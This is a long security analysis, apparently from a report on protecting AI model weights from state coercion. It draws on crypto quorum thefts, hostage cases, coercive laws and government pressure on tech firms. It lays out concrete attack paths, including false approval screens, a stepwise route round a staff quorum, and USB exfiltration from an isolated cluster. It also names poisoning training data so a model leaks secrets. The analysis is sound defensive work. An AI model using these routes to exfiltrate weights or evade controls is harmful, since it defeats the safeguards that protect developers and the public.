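Cryptocurrency companies rely heavily on quorums, and their failures are unusually visible because blockchains are public. Sky Mavis created the Ronin blockchain for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, and every withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, and the Axie DAO, a community organization connected with the game, ran another.

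On paper this arrangement passes both of the tests for a k-of-n scheme. Someone who controlled all of Sky Mavis's validators would be one signature short of stealing the money, and the other five validators could carry on without them. There was nothing to spare in either direction, however. Ronin's *Community Alert* and the company's later reports describe how the attackers got the fifth signature:

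1. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle. It asked the Axie DAO to help it provide free transactions, and the DAO gave it permission to sign some transactions on the DAO's behalf.
2. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.
3. Attackers fooled a Sky Mavis employee with a phishing attack, as ForkLog reports, and used that employee's access to get into the company's systems. They gained control of its four validators.
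4. The attackers then went through the server for free transactions and used the forgotten permission to obtain the DAO's signature.
5. On March 23, 2022, they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million digital dollars, together worth more than $600 million.

Sky Mavis didn't notice the theft for six days. It found out on March 29, according to Fortune (2022), after a customer couldn't make a withdrawal. The thieves had used valid signatures from the required number of validators, so the bridge processed the theft like any other withdrawal.

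The attackers needed to deceive only one employee. A state could have compelled the same person to log in and obtained the same five signatures. A diagram of who ran which validator wouldn't have shown this weakness, because it would have listed two independent organizations. A developer's list of what each employee could do alone therefore has to include approvals from other organizations' systems, and someone has to update it after every temporary permission.

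The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) reports that Sky Mavis raised the quorum to eight of nine and planned to add more validators, eventually reaching 100. With a quorum of eight, the same five validators would no longer be enough to approve a withdrawal. But all withdrawals would now stop if any two validators went offline, and a company under that kind of pressure tends to look for shortcuts, as Sky Mavis did in November 2021. Increasing the number of validators to 100 would help only if different people controlled them.

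### Bybit: signers with a false screen

In the Bybit theft of February 2025, nobody had to collect the signers' keys, because the signers used them on the thieves' behalf. Bybit is a cryptocurrency exchange. It kept a large amount of ether in a cold wallet, meant to be safer because its keys stay offline, and several authorized people had to sign every transaction. They prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by another company, Safe. Investigators blame the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea, for what happened next:

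1. The hackers infected the laptop of a developer at Safe. CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* explains that they got around multi-factor authentication by using sessions in which the developer had already logged in to Amazon's cloud.
2. They added malicious code to Safe's website. It did nothing unusual until Bybit was about to make a transaction.
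3. Bybit's signers opened what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, and approved it.
4. The request that they actually signed gave the hackers control of the program that managed the wallet, as NCC Group describes in its analysis.
5. The hackers emptied the wallet, which held about $1.5 billion.

The security firm Sygnia, which investigated the theft, found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Bybit had a quorum of honest people doing their jobs, but they depended on a single laptop at a supplier, and probably none of them knew whose it was.

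The cryptocurrency firm Radiant Capital had earlier lost money in a similar way. According to the security company CertiK, attackers posed as a former contractor and sent a file containing malware, which infected several developers' computers. The screens showed legitimate transactions while the signers' hardware devices received malicious ones. The signers checked the transactions by hand and ran simulations, but neither revealed the problem.

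Adding signers doesn't help if they all rely on the same website, because one false display can deceive them all. The defense is to give them different ways of reading a request. One might use the ordinary website, while another decodes the raw request with separate software on a computer that the website's developers can't change. The second signer would have seen that Bybit's supposed transfer changed who controlled the wallet. A rule could also impose a one-day delay on changes of control but not on payments. Automatic monitoring is less dependable because, as an expert told Communications of the ACM, a transaction approved through deception may look normal.

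For an AI developer, this means a state might also compel the people who write the software that shows requests to approvers. Those people may work for a supplier in another country. If officers forced one of them to change what the screen displays, an engineer at the AI company could file a request to export the weights, and her colleagues would see a request to restart a server. They could then approve the export without being threatened or persuaded, wherever they were.

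### Five ways for a quorum to fail

A second approver protects the weights only if several things are true. The attacker must not be able to control him through the first person. He must see the real request and understand it. There must be no way around him. And the developer must have put the rule into practice everywhere that it keeps the weights. Each of the cases broke at least one of these conditions:

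| Failure | Clearest case | How officers with one compelled person could use it | How a developer could test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common control | Ronin | Compel someone whose access can produce several approvals | Work out how many approvals each account could cause |
| Deceived approvers | Bybit | Compel someone who maintains the approval screen | Show false details in a drill and see who notices |
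| Unqualified approvers | Digital escorts | Make an engineer disguise a harmful change as a routine one | Plant imitation bad requests among real ones |
| Exceptions | Root key in April 2020 | Create or declare an emergency | Rehearse the emergency and see who ends up with a quorum |
| Rules not put into practice | NSA | Make an engineer use a copy or machine that the rule misses | Have one employee try to get the weights alone |

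These failures can occur together. Ronin's attackers gained control of five validators because a temporary exception was still in place after it was no longer needed. The escorts were unqualified, and the government had an incomplete account of how the arrangement worked.

Raising the quorum, the obvious response to a failure and one Sky Mavis tried, mainly helps when one party controls several approvers. It does little when all the approvers rely on the same screen and that screen shows false information. It can also make exceptions more likely, because a larger quorum is harder to assemble. A third approver who can't read code is no better than a second, and may make each of them less careful because the others have signed too.

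Nobody threatened an approver in any of these cases. The Ronin and Bybit attackers found it easier to go through one person whose access let them get around the quorum than to win over the whole quorum. A state holding one engineer would probably look for a similar way around before trying to detain anyone else. A developer can therefore learn a lot about its resistance to compulsion from ordinary penetration tests, if the testers start with one employee's full cooperation.

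The cases can't show how often quorums fail. Thefts worth hundreds of millions of dollars make the news, but an attacker who needs three more signatures usually gives up without anyone writing about it, and a company that blocks an attempt may keep quiet to avoid revealing its defenses. The five types are a list of things to check and don't show that multi-person control usually fails.

### Kidnapping people for their keys

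The closest parallel to a coerced engineer is a large cryptocurrency holder. Both can be forced to give up a small secret or a few minutes of access, and neither can take back what they hand over. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) describes physical coercion of cryptocurrency holders as a distinct and emerging threat, reported in several countries. In one American case, attackers allegedly held an investor captive and beat him to get his private keys and passwords. In France, police freed the victim of a kidnapping linked to the family of a wealthy cryptocurrency entrepreneur. The kidnappers had demanded a ransom in digital assets.

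Shared custody might have helped the American investor if his captors had believed him when he said he couldn't move the money alone. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* recommends shared custody, along with company policies for dealing with coercion. This is expert advice that neither of the two cases tests.

The French case suggests a weakness in shared custody. Kidnappers who take a key holder's relative leave him free to collect the other signatures for them. He knows his co-holders and can explain exactly what he needs, and because his distress is real, they might well sign out of sympathy. The people who hold key shares at an AI developer could face the same plea from a colleague whose parents are in custody, and a quorum requirement would stop the release of model weights only if they were prepared to refuse her. It would be cruel to leave that decision to them during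 the crisis. The company could decide beforehand that holders may never release weights to help a hostage, and could promise families legal and diplomatic help instead.

*Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023), a survey of people affected by a breach at a cryptocurrency wallet company, reports two instances of exposure to a physical threat and 30 respondents with moderate to extreme concerns about their physical safety. The researchers warn that their numbers are too small to estimate how common serious attacks are. People who had suffered from the breach may also have been more willing to respond than those who had not.

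Data on attacks like these is also biased. Robbers who leave empty-handed because the key was split may never appear in a count of cryptocurrency thefts, and victims may not want to tell the police how much they own. State coercion is probably even less visible, because the orders can be secret. Criminals work under time pressure and risk arrest, but a government can hold someone for months, so a delay that defeats kidnappers might not defeat a government.

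The wallet company's customers had reason to worry, because a list of people with valuable keys is useful to a kidnapper. IANA deliberately publishes such a list. It can accept the risk because each crypto officer has only a key to a box in a guarded building, and each recovery holder has only one of the five shares needed to decrypt backups kept in the same buildings. If an AI developer's share holders keep working credentials at home, publishing their names would put them at much greater risk. The developer would do better to limit what each holder carries, as IANA does, before it tells anyone who they are.

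## What laws and past cases show about orders that no one person can carry out

If police detained one of the internet's crypto officers, he could truthfully tell them that he can't sign anything alone. An engineer who holds one of five key shares could likewise say that she can't unlock her company's weights alone. How much this helps her depends on the law the officers are using and on what they think her employer would do to get her back.

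Five legal powers in four countries differ in whom they compel and what they require. The *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) obliges citizens and organizations to help the intelligence agencies. Section 3LA of Australia's Crimes Act (reproduced by AustLII) lets a magistrate order someone to help police get into a computer. In the UK, disclosure notices under the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* require keys or decrypted data, and technical capability notices under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* require communications companies to build or keep the means to help. A US statute requires providers to hand over the data they control, wherever they store it.

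| Power | Can it name an employee? | Does it excuse inability? | Must the addressee help get the missing parts? | Can it change the design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's intelligence law | Yes | The text doesn't say | Probably | Not explicitly |
| Australia's section 3LA | Yes | Yes | Yes, within reason | No |
| UK disclosure notice | Yes, but usually a senior officer | Yes, but she may need evidence | Sometimes | No |
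| UK technical capability notice | No, only the company | A minister must consider feasibility | The company must take the steps specified | Yes |
| US rule on controlled data | No, only the provider | It covers only what the provider controls | The provider must collect what it controls abroad | No |

### China and Australia

Article 7 of China's intelligence law requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work. Translations differ on whether Article 14 lets intelligence agencies "request" necessary help, as in the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, or "require" it, as in China Justice Observer's summary. The summary lists the law as still valid after an amendment in April 2018. The difference in wording would matter little to a detained engineer, because under Article 28 anyone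 who obstructs intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime.

The law doesn't specify whether being unable to help counts as obstruction. An engineer could argue that it doesn't, but the security agencies can impose the detention themselves. She could also name the other people who hold key shares, and an agency could easily treat that as necessary assistance.

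Articles 7 and 14 refer to citizens, so a foreign engineer on a visit seems to fall outside them. Article 16 is broader and lets officials question "individuals" and collect relevant files and objects, so they could take her laptop and ask who else has a share of the key. No article mentions redesigning a product, though Article 17 lets officials requisition buildings and communication tools and install equipment there.

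According to the analysis published by Canada's intelligence service, the law mostly put existing practice into writing, including compelling citizens to cooperate. If so, gaps in the law's wording offer little protection.

Australia's section 3LA is much more precise. A magistrate can name an employee or contractor of the computer's owner, someone who uses or has used the computer, or a current or former system administrator. That person must know something about the system or its protections. The order can cover data "accessible from" the computer as well as data on it, which might include weights on a server abroad. Police must also suspect that the computer holds or gives access to evidence of a crime, so an agency that only wants a model would first need a criminal investigation.

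Disobeying the order is an offense only if the person is "capable of complying." The maximum sentence is five years, or ten if the underlying investigation concerns a serious offense or serious terrorism offense. This is the clearest inability defense of the five, but it applies to each requirement in the order separately, so an engineer who can't decrypt the weights can still type her password, hand over her own share and say who has the others.

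Courts have dealt with simpler facts. A Federal Court of Australia judgment concerns a 2018 order that required a Mr. Luppino to help police get into one seized Samsung phone. A judge had declared the order invalid, and that ruling went to appeal. Section 3LA, which provides for such orders, was still in the November 2025 compilation of the *Crimes Act 1914*.

Orders to change a design come under separate powers. The Parliament of Australia's *Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act 2018*, which amended the Crimes Act, also created notices that can require communications companies to build new ways to assist the authorities. These notices may not require a systemic weakness. A developer could argue that permanently lowering its quorum would be a systemic weakness, but it would be harder to argue this about exporting one file once.

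### What a British notice does to one key share

The British disclosure notice is the most useful of these powers to study because the Act deals with people who have only part of what the police need. Suppose the police have lawfully seized an encrypted copy of a model, and an engineer in London holds one of five key shares, any three of which can decrypt it.

1. The police can treat her share as a key, since the Act defines a key as data that gives access "with or without other keys."
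2. If the company or her colleagues also have the key, the police should normally serve the notice on a director or another senior officer. They can go straight to her if telling the senior officer would defeat the purpose.
3. She can't decrypt the file without the other shares, so she must hand over the one she has.
4. If she knowingly refuses, she faces up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case.
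5. The notice can order her to keep it secret. Telling someone anyway can bring up to five years.

This leaves the police with only one share. However, the Act treats people as possessing whatever is held by anyone under their control, and whatever they have an immediate right to obtain. On that definition, a company possesses all its employees' shares, with no stated limit on where the employees are. A notice could therefore require the company to hand over enough shares to decrypt the file, although the company could choose which three.

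If prosecutors show that an engineer once had a key, the court presumes that she still has it. To use the inability defense, she must produce enough evidence to put this in doubt, and the prosecutors must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that she still has the key. An engineer who gives up her share before a trip should therefore have a dated record of this from her employer. Without one, she might still end up in court even if the lockout protects the weights.

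If she gives up her share, she may also have to tell the police more. Someone who used to have the key must disclose information that would help the police find it, such as the name of the colleague who has it now. The Act doesn't clearly require this of someone who still has her own share and never had the others.

A notice can't require someone to hand over a key they use only for electronic signatures, and this exception is worth designing for. It may cover the login key in a security token or a share used only to sign approvals. It protects the key itself, but another kind of order might still require the holder to use it.

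The other exception, which concerns secrecy, gives a person a defense if the warning came entirely from software designed to show that a key is no longer secure, and she couldn't reasonably have been expected to stop it. So a device that automatically reports an exposed share could alert holders in other countries without making the engineer a criminal. The company would have to install it well before any notice arrived, and a court might still ask whether she could have switched it off.

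Other safeguards in the Act do little for model weights, because they protect the key and the state wants the decrypted weights themselves. In ordinary cases, the addressee may hand over decrypted data and keep the key, and the authorities must destroy their records of a disclosed key once they no longer need it.

### Powers that address the company

A UK government minister can give a company a technical capability notice with a Judicial Commissioner's approval. The notice can require the company to remove encryption that the company itself applied, and companies outside the UK can also receive one. Before giving a notice, the minister must consult the company and consider whether compliance is technically feasible and what it would cost. Under section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the company must comply with the notice, and neither it nor its staff may reveal the notice without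 permission. The government enforces these duties in the civil courts.

It is therefore the minister's job to weigh feasibility, and the company can't simply plead infeasibility afterwards. It can ask for a review, and it need not comply with the disputed part of the notice in the meantime. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* bars it from making relevant changes during that review, and also lets the minister require companies to report certain changes before making them. If moving key shares abroad or raising a quorum counted as such a change, a developer that waited for a notice before improving its design would be too late.

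These notices apply to postal and telecommunications operators and support warrants for communications and related data. An AI developer may not be such an operator, and its model weights aren't anyone's communications. Still, Parliament has created a power to order a redesign in secret, and another legislature could copy it for AI companies.

The US statute requires communications and remote computing providers to disclose customers' data in their "possession, custody, or control," whether it is inside or outside the country. Congress added this requirement in March 2018, according to the history in Justia's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021). Swire (2020) explains in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that the test is control rather than location. Before the statute, Microsoft had fought a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland.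 In its 2017 petition to the Supreme Court in that case, published by the National Security Archive, the government argued that even an ordinary subpoena had long reached documents that its recipient controls abroad.

The statute covers customers' data, which includes a developer's weights if the developer stores them with an American cloud company. A court order might then reach the encrypted file in any of the provider's data centers, but a provider that has no shares of the key can supply only the encrypted file. A provider that also has the key can be asked for it. Microsoft gets about 20 official requests a year for recovery keys that customers of BitLocker, its encryption for Windows computers, have stored with it, according to CyberScoop's *If you don’t control your keys, you don’t control your data*. The writer runs a company that sells encryption, but the figure comes from Microsoft.

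The important question for key shares is who controls the holders. If a developer in California can tell an employee in Zurich to send her share, an American court may well decide that the developer controls the share. That argument would be much weaker if the holder were an independent trustee whose contract forbids her to release the share on the developer's instructions alone.

### When European regulators accept a split

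European privacy regulators have written down what would make a split across countries legally meaningful. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, advises companies that send personal data to countries whose governments might demand it. EDPB (2021) accepts split processing as an effective safeguard if the sender divides the data among independent processors and meets six conditions:

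1. No part can be interpreted or linked to a person without additional information.
2. Each part goes to a separate processor in a different jurisdiction.
3. If the processors compute something jointly, none of them learns anything it didn't already know.
4. The method of computing is secure against active attackers.
5. The sender has analyzed what the authorities may already know and concluded that they couldn't identify anyone from the parts.
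6. There is no evidence that the authorities in these places collaborate in a way that would give them all the parts and let them abuse the data. No single authority may have the power to get all the parts either.

The last condition is the legal counterpart of the rule that cooperating states count as one. It is also the hardest to satisfy, because intelligence agencies don't publish all their agreements, and a lack of evidence may only mean that they cooperate quietly. A developer with a lot to lose should therefore ask for more than the EDPB does.

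The processors must also be independent, so five employees of one company wouldn't qualify, nor would five subsidiaries under one head office. Because the sender merges the results at the end, the scheme protects the data from the governments of the processors' countries but not from the sender's own government.

The EDPB is "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" for data that a foreign cloud provider must read unencrypted, where the local authorities' powers go further than is necessary and proportionate. It reaches the same conclusion when a company gives a foreign branch remote access to readable data. Those cases resemble a model running on a foreign server and an engineer logging in from a foreign office. The guidance concerns privacy law and doesn't bind anyone who stores weights, and its conditions are based on the regulators' judgment, not on tests. Still, the conditions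 are a good checklist for deciding whether a developer's key shares are really held by separate parties.

### Four cases of pressure

No public case involves a split key to model weights. The closest cases involve email, messages and an election app, and they differ in what the person under pressure could deliver. The accounts come from court documents, company statements and the press.

Lavabit was an encrypted email service in Texas, and its owner, Ladar Levison, had the private key that protected its users' connections. In 2013 the FBI wanted information about one customer, widely understood to be Edward Snowden. A federal court ordered Levison to hand over the key, which could have exposed all his other customers. He supplied it as 11 pages of tiny print. The court then fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy. After two days he provided one and closed the service. An appeals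 court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, mainly because he hadn't properly raised his objections earlier.

The fines worked quickly because Levison could end them by himself at any moment. American courts generally don't hold people in civil contempt for failing to do the impossible, but they are less forgiving toward people who made compliance impossible in order to avoid an order. A developer that splits its key for ordinary security reasons, years before any dispute, is therefore in a better position than one that splits it after the authorities first contact it.

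In March 2016, Brazilian police detained Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice president, because WhatsApp hadn't given a judge messages for a drug investigation. Dzodan had nothing to hand over. Facebook owned WhatsApp, but he didn't work for WhatsApp, which said it couldn't provide information it didn't have. A higher court freed him the next day. In May, the judge who had ordered the arrest blocked WhatsApp throughout the country, until another court lifted the block. WhatsApp's inability to comply may have helped Dzodan, but the block shifted the pressure to the company's service and its millions of Brazilian users.

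Apple and Google could easily comply when Russia wanted an app removed from their stores. The app belonged to allies of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny and recommended candidates, and both companies removed it as voting began in September 2021. According to press accounts, the authorities had threatened to prosecute named local employees. According to a later account based on anonymous sources, agents came to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to get the app removed, then found her again at the hotel where Google had moved her.

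It isn't clear whether she could have removed the app herself. The agents didn't need to know, because they were using her to pressure people outside Russia who could remove it. Even if Google had required five signatures from five countries to remove an app, it could still have collected them that afternoon.

The messaging service Telegram is the closest case to split custody. It has long claimed that it divides the keys to users' cloud data among several jurisdictions, so that a government would need court orders from several countries. In August 2024, French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov. Prosecutors accused him of complicity in crimes committed on Telegram and of refusing to give the authorities information. A judge released him on bail of 5 million euros but barred him from leaving France. In September, Telegram announced that it would give the authorities the phone numbers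 and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Its earlier policy had mentioned such disclosures only for terror suspects.

Telegram's policy change doesn't show that its key-splitting failed. There is no public evidence that Telegram combined its keys for France or handed over the contents of chats, and a company can give out phone numbers without using the keys. Telegram may also have had other reasons to change its policy. But the French authorities didn't need court orders from several countries to arrest the man who could set Telegram's policy in all of those countries. Telegram's servers also have to read users' cloud chats to deliver them, so its staff presumably have some way to combine the key pieces.

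### Orders that go over the holders' heads

Apple has twice faced a demand to change its products, and neither demand depended on how many employees would have to cooperate. In February 2016, a US magistrate judge ordered it to write software that would let the FBI keep guessing the passcode of a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Only Apple could do this, because the phone accepted only software signed by Apple. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks.

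If Apple had required five employees to sign each piece of software, it would still have had to find five to comply with the order. Individual refusals could have mattered more, and some Apple engineers reportedly said they would resign rather than do the work. This was never tested, because the government withdrew its request in March after someone else unlocked the phone. No higher court decided whether a judge can make a company write software to help unlock a phone.

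The British dispute involved a stronger kind of inability. Apple offers a setting that encrypts most of a customer's cloud backup with keys that Apple doesn't have. In early 2025 the press reported that the UK had given Apple a technical capability notice demanding access to such backups. To comply, Apple would have had to change the design. In February it instead stopped offering the setting to new users in the UK, and it challenged the notice before a tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand, but by October the press was reporting a new notice, limited to British users.

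Apple avoided building a way into the existing system, but it can decrypt the backups of British customers who could no longer turn on the setting. The state obtained a weaker design for these customers without compelling any engineer and without the public ever seeing the notice.

AI developers could face similar pressure. In February 2026, the US government reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. This 1950 law lets the president direct companies to prioritize work for national defense. According to press accounts, the dispute was about restrictions on how the military could use Claude, so it isn't evidence that the government tried to seize model weights. It is uncertain whether the Act could force a developer to hand over weights, and a threat shows much less about what the law allows than an order upheld in court would.

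A company-level order for weights could get past a staff quorum in this way:

1. The government serves the order on the developer's management and forbids anyone to disclose it.
2. Management instructs the share holders to release their shares. Those who are employees have to choose between obeying and losing their jobs.
3. If holders abroad refuse, management replaces them, provided that the scheme lets it appoint new ones.
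4. If this fails too, management tells engineers at home to change the software on the running servers so that it saves the decrypted weights to a disk. Nobody needs a share for this.

Independent holders can block the second and third steps. Only restrictions on the running servers can block the fourth, and a government may also be able to compel the people who maintain those restrictions. A developer probably can't keep weights from a determined government if the servers that run them are in that government's territory.

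It matters to an engineer whether officials can get what they want from her or must go to her employer. The company has lawyers, can ask for a review and may be able to make the dispute public, none of which she can count on when questioned alone. The British rule that most notices go to a senior officer of the company reflects a similar preference for dealing with the employer.

### Does inability free her or make her a hostage?

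The argument for splitting the key is that officers have no reason to detain an engineer who can't help them. This assumes that pV is no greater than C, where V is the model's value to the state, C is what the state loses by detaining her, and p is the chance that detaining her gets it the model. If pV is greater than C, detaining her makes sense.

There are two ways it could work. She might hand over the weights herself, with probability d. If she doesn't, her employer might do so to free her, with probability h. Then

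p = d + (1 − d)h.

Splitting the key brings d close to zero, but p only falls to h. Suppose the state values the model at $1 billion and expects the detention to cost it $20 million in diplomatic trouble and lost trade. It then has a reason to detain her if h is more than 2 percent. The figures are invented, but a leading model is valuable enough that even a small chance of a ransom could tempt a government.

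Those who think inability protects her can reply that it also changes C and h. If she could hand over the weights alone, the officers could finish within hours, and perhaps nobody would ever know. To use her as a hostage, they have to tell her company what they want. The company can then warn its other staff and call its own government, which would probably forbid the exchange and might retaliate. A state that would quietly pressure a traveler might not want an open confrontation over her. The company would also be giving up something far more valuable than an app in a store, and would expect more demands if it gave in once.

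The opposite argument is that splitting the key can leave a detained engineer worse off, because she can no longer end her ordeal by complying. Her freedom depends on people in other countries, and the state can use her only to make them suffer. The Russian threats worked even though the staff threatened may have had no power over the decision, and the threats stayed out of the news at first. A state can also begin with a smaller demand that a worried employer might accept, such as access to an older model. Officers can also correctly point out that the company chose this design and could undo it.

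The cases fit the second argument better, mainly because they separate what the person could do from what the company could do:

| Case | Could the person deliver? | Could the company deliver? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavabit | Yes | Yes | The owner surrendered the key |
| Brazil | No | It said it couldn't | Release after a day, then a block on the service |
| Russia | Unclear | Yes | The companies removed the app |
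| Telegram | Yes, by changing policy | Yes, for phone numbers and internet addresses | New disclosure policy within a month |

The company's ability to comply seems to matter more than the employee's, but there are only four cases, and they differ in other ways. Dzodan could turn to an appeals court that was willing to overrule the judge, which staff in Moscow couldn't count on. Cases in which officers gave up because an employee couldn't help, or secretly got what they wanted, would rarely become public.

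The cases and the calculation together suggest that a split key protects an engineer well against officers who want a quick, quiet handover, but much less against a state prepared to negotiate with her employer. To lower that risk, the developer has to make itself unable to deliver the weights in the time a state would be willing to hold her. It could give the deciding shares to outside trustees who must refuse while anyone is in custody, and impose a long waiting period on any change to that rule. It should announce both measures before anyone travels.

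The developer can also avoid placing employees where a state can threaten them. In July 2021, two months before its parliamentary election, Russia passed a law requiring large foreign internet companies to open local offices. A company that complies with such a law puts employees within the state's reach, whether or not they hold key shares. It could staff the office with people who know little about its models, but this would protect the weights but not the employees, because the state can threaten a sales manager as easily as an engineer.

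Rules that stop a company from handing over model weights as ransom also remove one way to free a kidnapped employee. The company should explain this to key-share holders and traveling engineers before they accept the role, and let them decline it without harming their careers.

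## Knowledge that cannot be split: storage architecture and algorithmic secrets

Suppose every safeguard works. The engineer has left her key share at home, her laptop is empty, and her employer has suspended her account and refuses to trade the weights for her release. The officers can still ask her questions, and in some countries she has a legal duty to answer. After three years at the company, she knows things that would help them steal the weights, and things that would help their own developers build a better model without the stolen weights.

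### When the enemy knows the system

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One of them led to what cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is small, and its owner can replace it quickly. The rest of the system is in the manuals, the machines and the memories of everyone who has worked with it, so it will probably leak and is hard to change.

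A developer can test whether its storage meets this principle by giving hired attackers a list of everything the engineer could say about how the company stores its weights, then seeing whether they can get the weights. If they can't, the company can tell her before she travels that she may answer any question about storage, which is much kinder than asking her to keep quiet. If the attackers succeed, some fact on the list works like a key and needs to be protected like one.

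The mathematics of key shares passes this test easily, since Shamir's scheme has been in textbooks for decades. The people and machines around the key are harder to protect. The engineer could tell the officers:

- where the copies are, including backups, copies at a partner's data center and copies that researchers made for convenience
- who holds key shares or approves requests, where they live and when they next travel
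- who can use emergency access, and what counts as an emergency
- which weaknesses the company hasn't fixed, such as an unlocked server rack or an alarm that goes off so often that staff ignore it

None of these facts decrypts anything, but they tell a state's hackers where to work. A failed demand for the weights could turn into a break-in like this:

1. The officers demand the weights. The engineer explains that she can't deliver them, and they believe her.
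2. They ask whether any other copies exist. She mentions that a team put last month's model on a test cluster without encrypting it, and that nobody has deleted it.
3. They ask how the cluster gets its software. It has no internet connection, so a contractor brings updates on a USB drive every Thursday.
4. They let her go home. Hackers infect the contractor's laptop, and his drive carries their malware into the cluster and the weights back out.

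The last step is plausible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the security company ESET's count of 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. They also mention that the attackers behind Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, had to attack five suppliers first. An insider who can name the right suppliers could save such attackers a lot of work.

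Suppose, for illustration, that the hackers know one of 40 servers has the stray copy, and that each break-in has a 5 percent chance of setting off an alarm that stops them. If they try the servers in random order, they find the copy unnoticed about 41 percent of the time. If the engineer names the server, they succeed 95 percent of the time. Any developer that relies on noticing intruders while they search has the same problem, because an engineer who knows the location can shorten the search.

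### Facts that go out of date

The company can limit the damage by regularly changing the facts that an engineer knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency as up to 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million. If the company moves its test copies every month and destroys the old ones, a location that she reveals in March may be useless before such an operation is ready. The company can change passwords, network addresses, approval schedules and emergency procedures just as often, and fixing a weakness makes her knowledge of it out of date.

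Rotation is much less effective at protecting facts about buildings, suppliers and people. A company can't move a data center every month. It can replace someone who holds a key share, but only a few people may be qualified for the role, and the engineer probably knows most of them. Moving the weights also creates new copies and gives someone temporary access to them, so a developer that moves its main copy too often may add more risk than it removes.

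Two cheaper measures would help. The approval system could pass her requests to approvers whose names she never sees, so she can't tell the officers whom to detain next. The company could also keep a list, away from the travelers, of what each traveler knows. If she misses an evening call, staff can start changing the items on her list immediately. If she comes home and is afraid to say she was questioned, nobody will change anything, so the company should promise beforehand not to punish travelers for what they said.

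### What counts as an algorithmic insight

A company cannot move an idea to another server or issue a new version of it to everyone except the officers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the first systematic plan for protecting such ideas in July 2026. They define algorithmic insights as ideas that can improve AI systems, for instance by making them cheaper to train or better at a task. Some insights concern training itself, such as how to design the network or clean the data. Others improve a model after its main training or make a finished model run faster. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything the whole field already knows.

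These ideas are valuable because they let developers train better models on the same hardware. The researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or close to a threefold gain each year. A country that obtained a full year of a rival's insights could therefore, in principle, do with $100 million of computing what would otherwise cost it about $300 million. Stolen weights give a thief one model to use right away, while a stolen insight improves every model he trains afterwards, as long as he has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

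How hard an insight is to protect depends on how large and complex it is, how many employees need it for their work, where it exists (in code, in documents or only in people's heads), and whether outsiders can infer it by watching the product. Its value to a thief depends on how easily it transfers to other models and hardware, and how long it stays useful before something replaces it or another developer discovers it.

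Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism behind today's language models, which is small enough that someone could give it away in a casual conversation at a party.

A finding by the AI company DeepMind is another example. In 2022 its researchers trained more than 400 models to find the best way to use a fixed amount of computation. They concluded that developers should train a smaller model on more text, with roughly 20 tokens for each weight. DeepMind published the result, but if the company had kept it secret, any member of the team could have disclosed it in one sentence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some of the industry's secrets are worth $100 million and consist of a few lines of code. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but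 the DeepMind case makes his claim easy to believe.

Some useful secrets are even shorter. An engineer might say that her team spent four months on a promising method that doesn't work on large models. The RAND study's coding scheme lists knowledge of what doesn't work as part of an insight's value, and gives a 30-minute call as an example of how people could share an insight.

### A terabyte and a few sentences

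A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the engineer had memorized them all and recited one per second, she would need almost 32,000 years. A 200-word description of an insight is about 1,200 bytes, and she could recite it in under 90 seconds.

A limit on outgoing data can't stop an engineer from sending an algorithmic secret, and she can also tell an officer in person without using the company's network.

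Key shares fail for another reason. A developer can encrypt the document that describes an insight and require three people to open it, but the researchers who use the insight have to read the document, and each of them then knows all of it. Holders of an encryption key can use it jointly without anyone learning it, but nobody can apply an idea that way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend threshold cryptography for a company's most sensitive keys. This is worth doing because it protects the files, but it doesn't protect what the readers remember.

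The developer could try to divide the ideas among teams. Suppose that a year's threefold gain in efficiency comes from five equally valuable insights, and that each team knows only one. Each insight then multiplies efficiency by the fifth root of three, or about 1.25. Officers who compel one person gain about 25 percent, and officers who compel people from two teams gain about 55 percent. Dividing the ideas therefore reduces the loss from each person, but officers still gain something from the first person they compel, whereas even two shares of a 3-of-5 key would give them nothing.

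### Twenty experts and 44 attack methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. They took 38 of these from RAND's earlier study of model weights and added six because people can communicate insights:

- drawing information out of an employee in a seemingly innocent conversation
- obtaining it from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside
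- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

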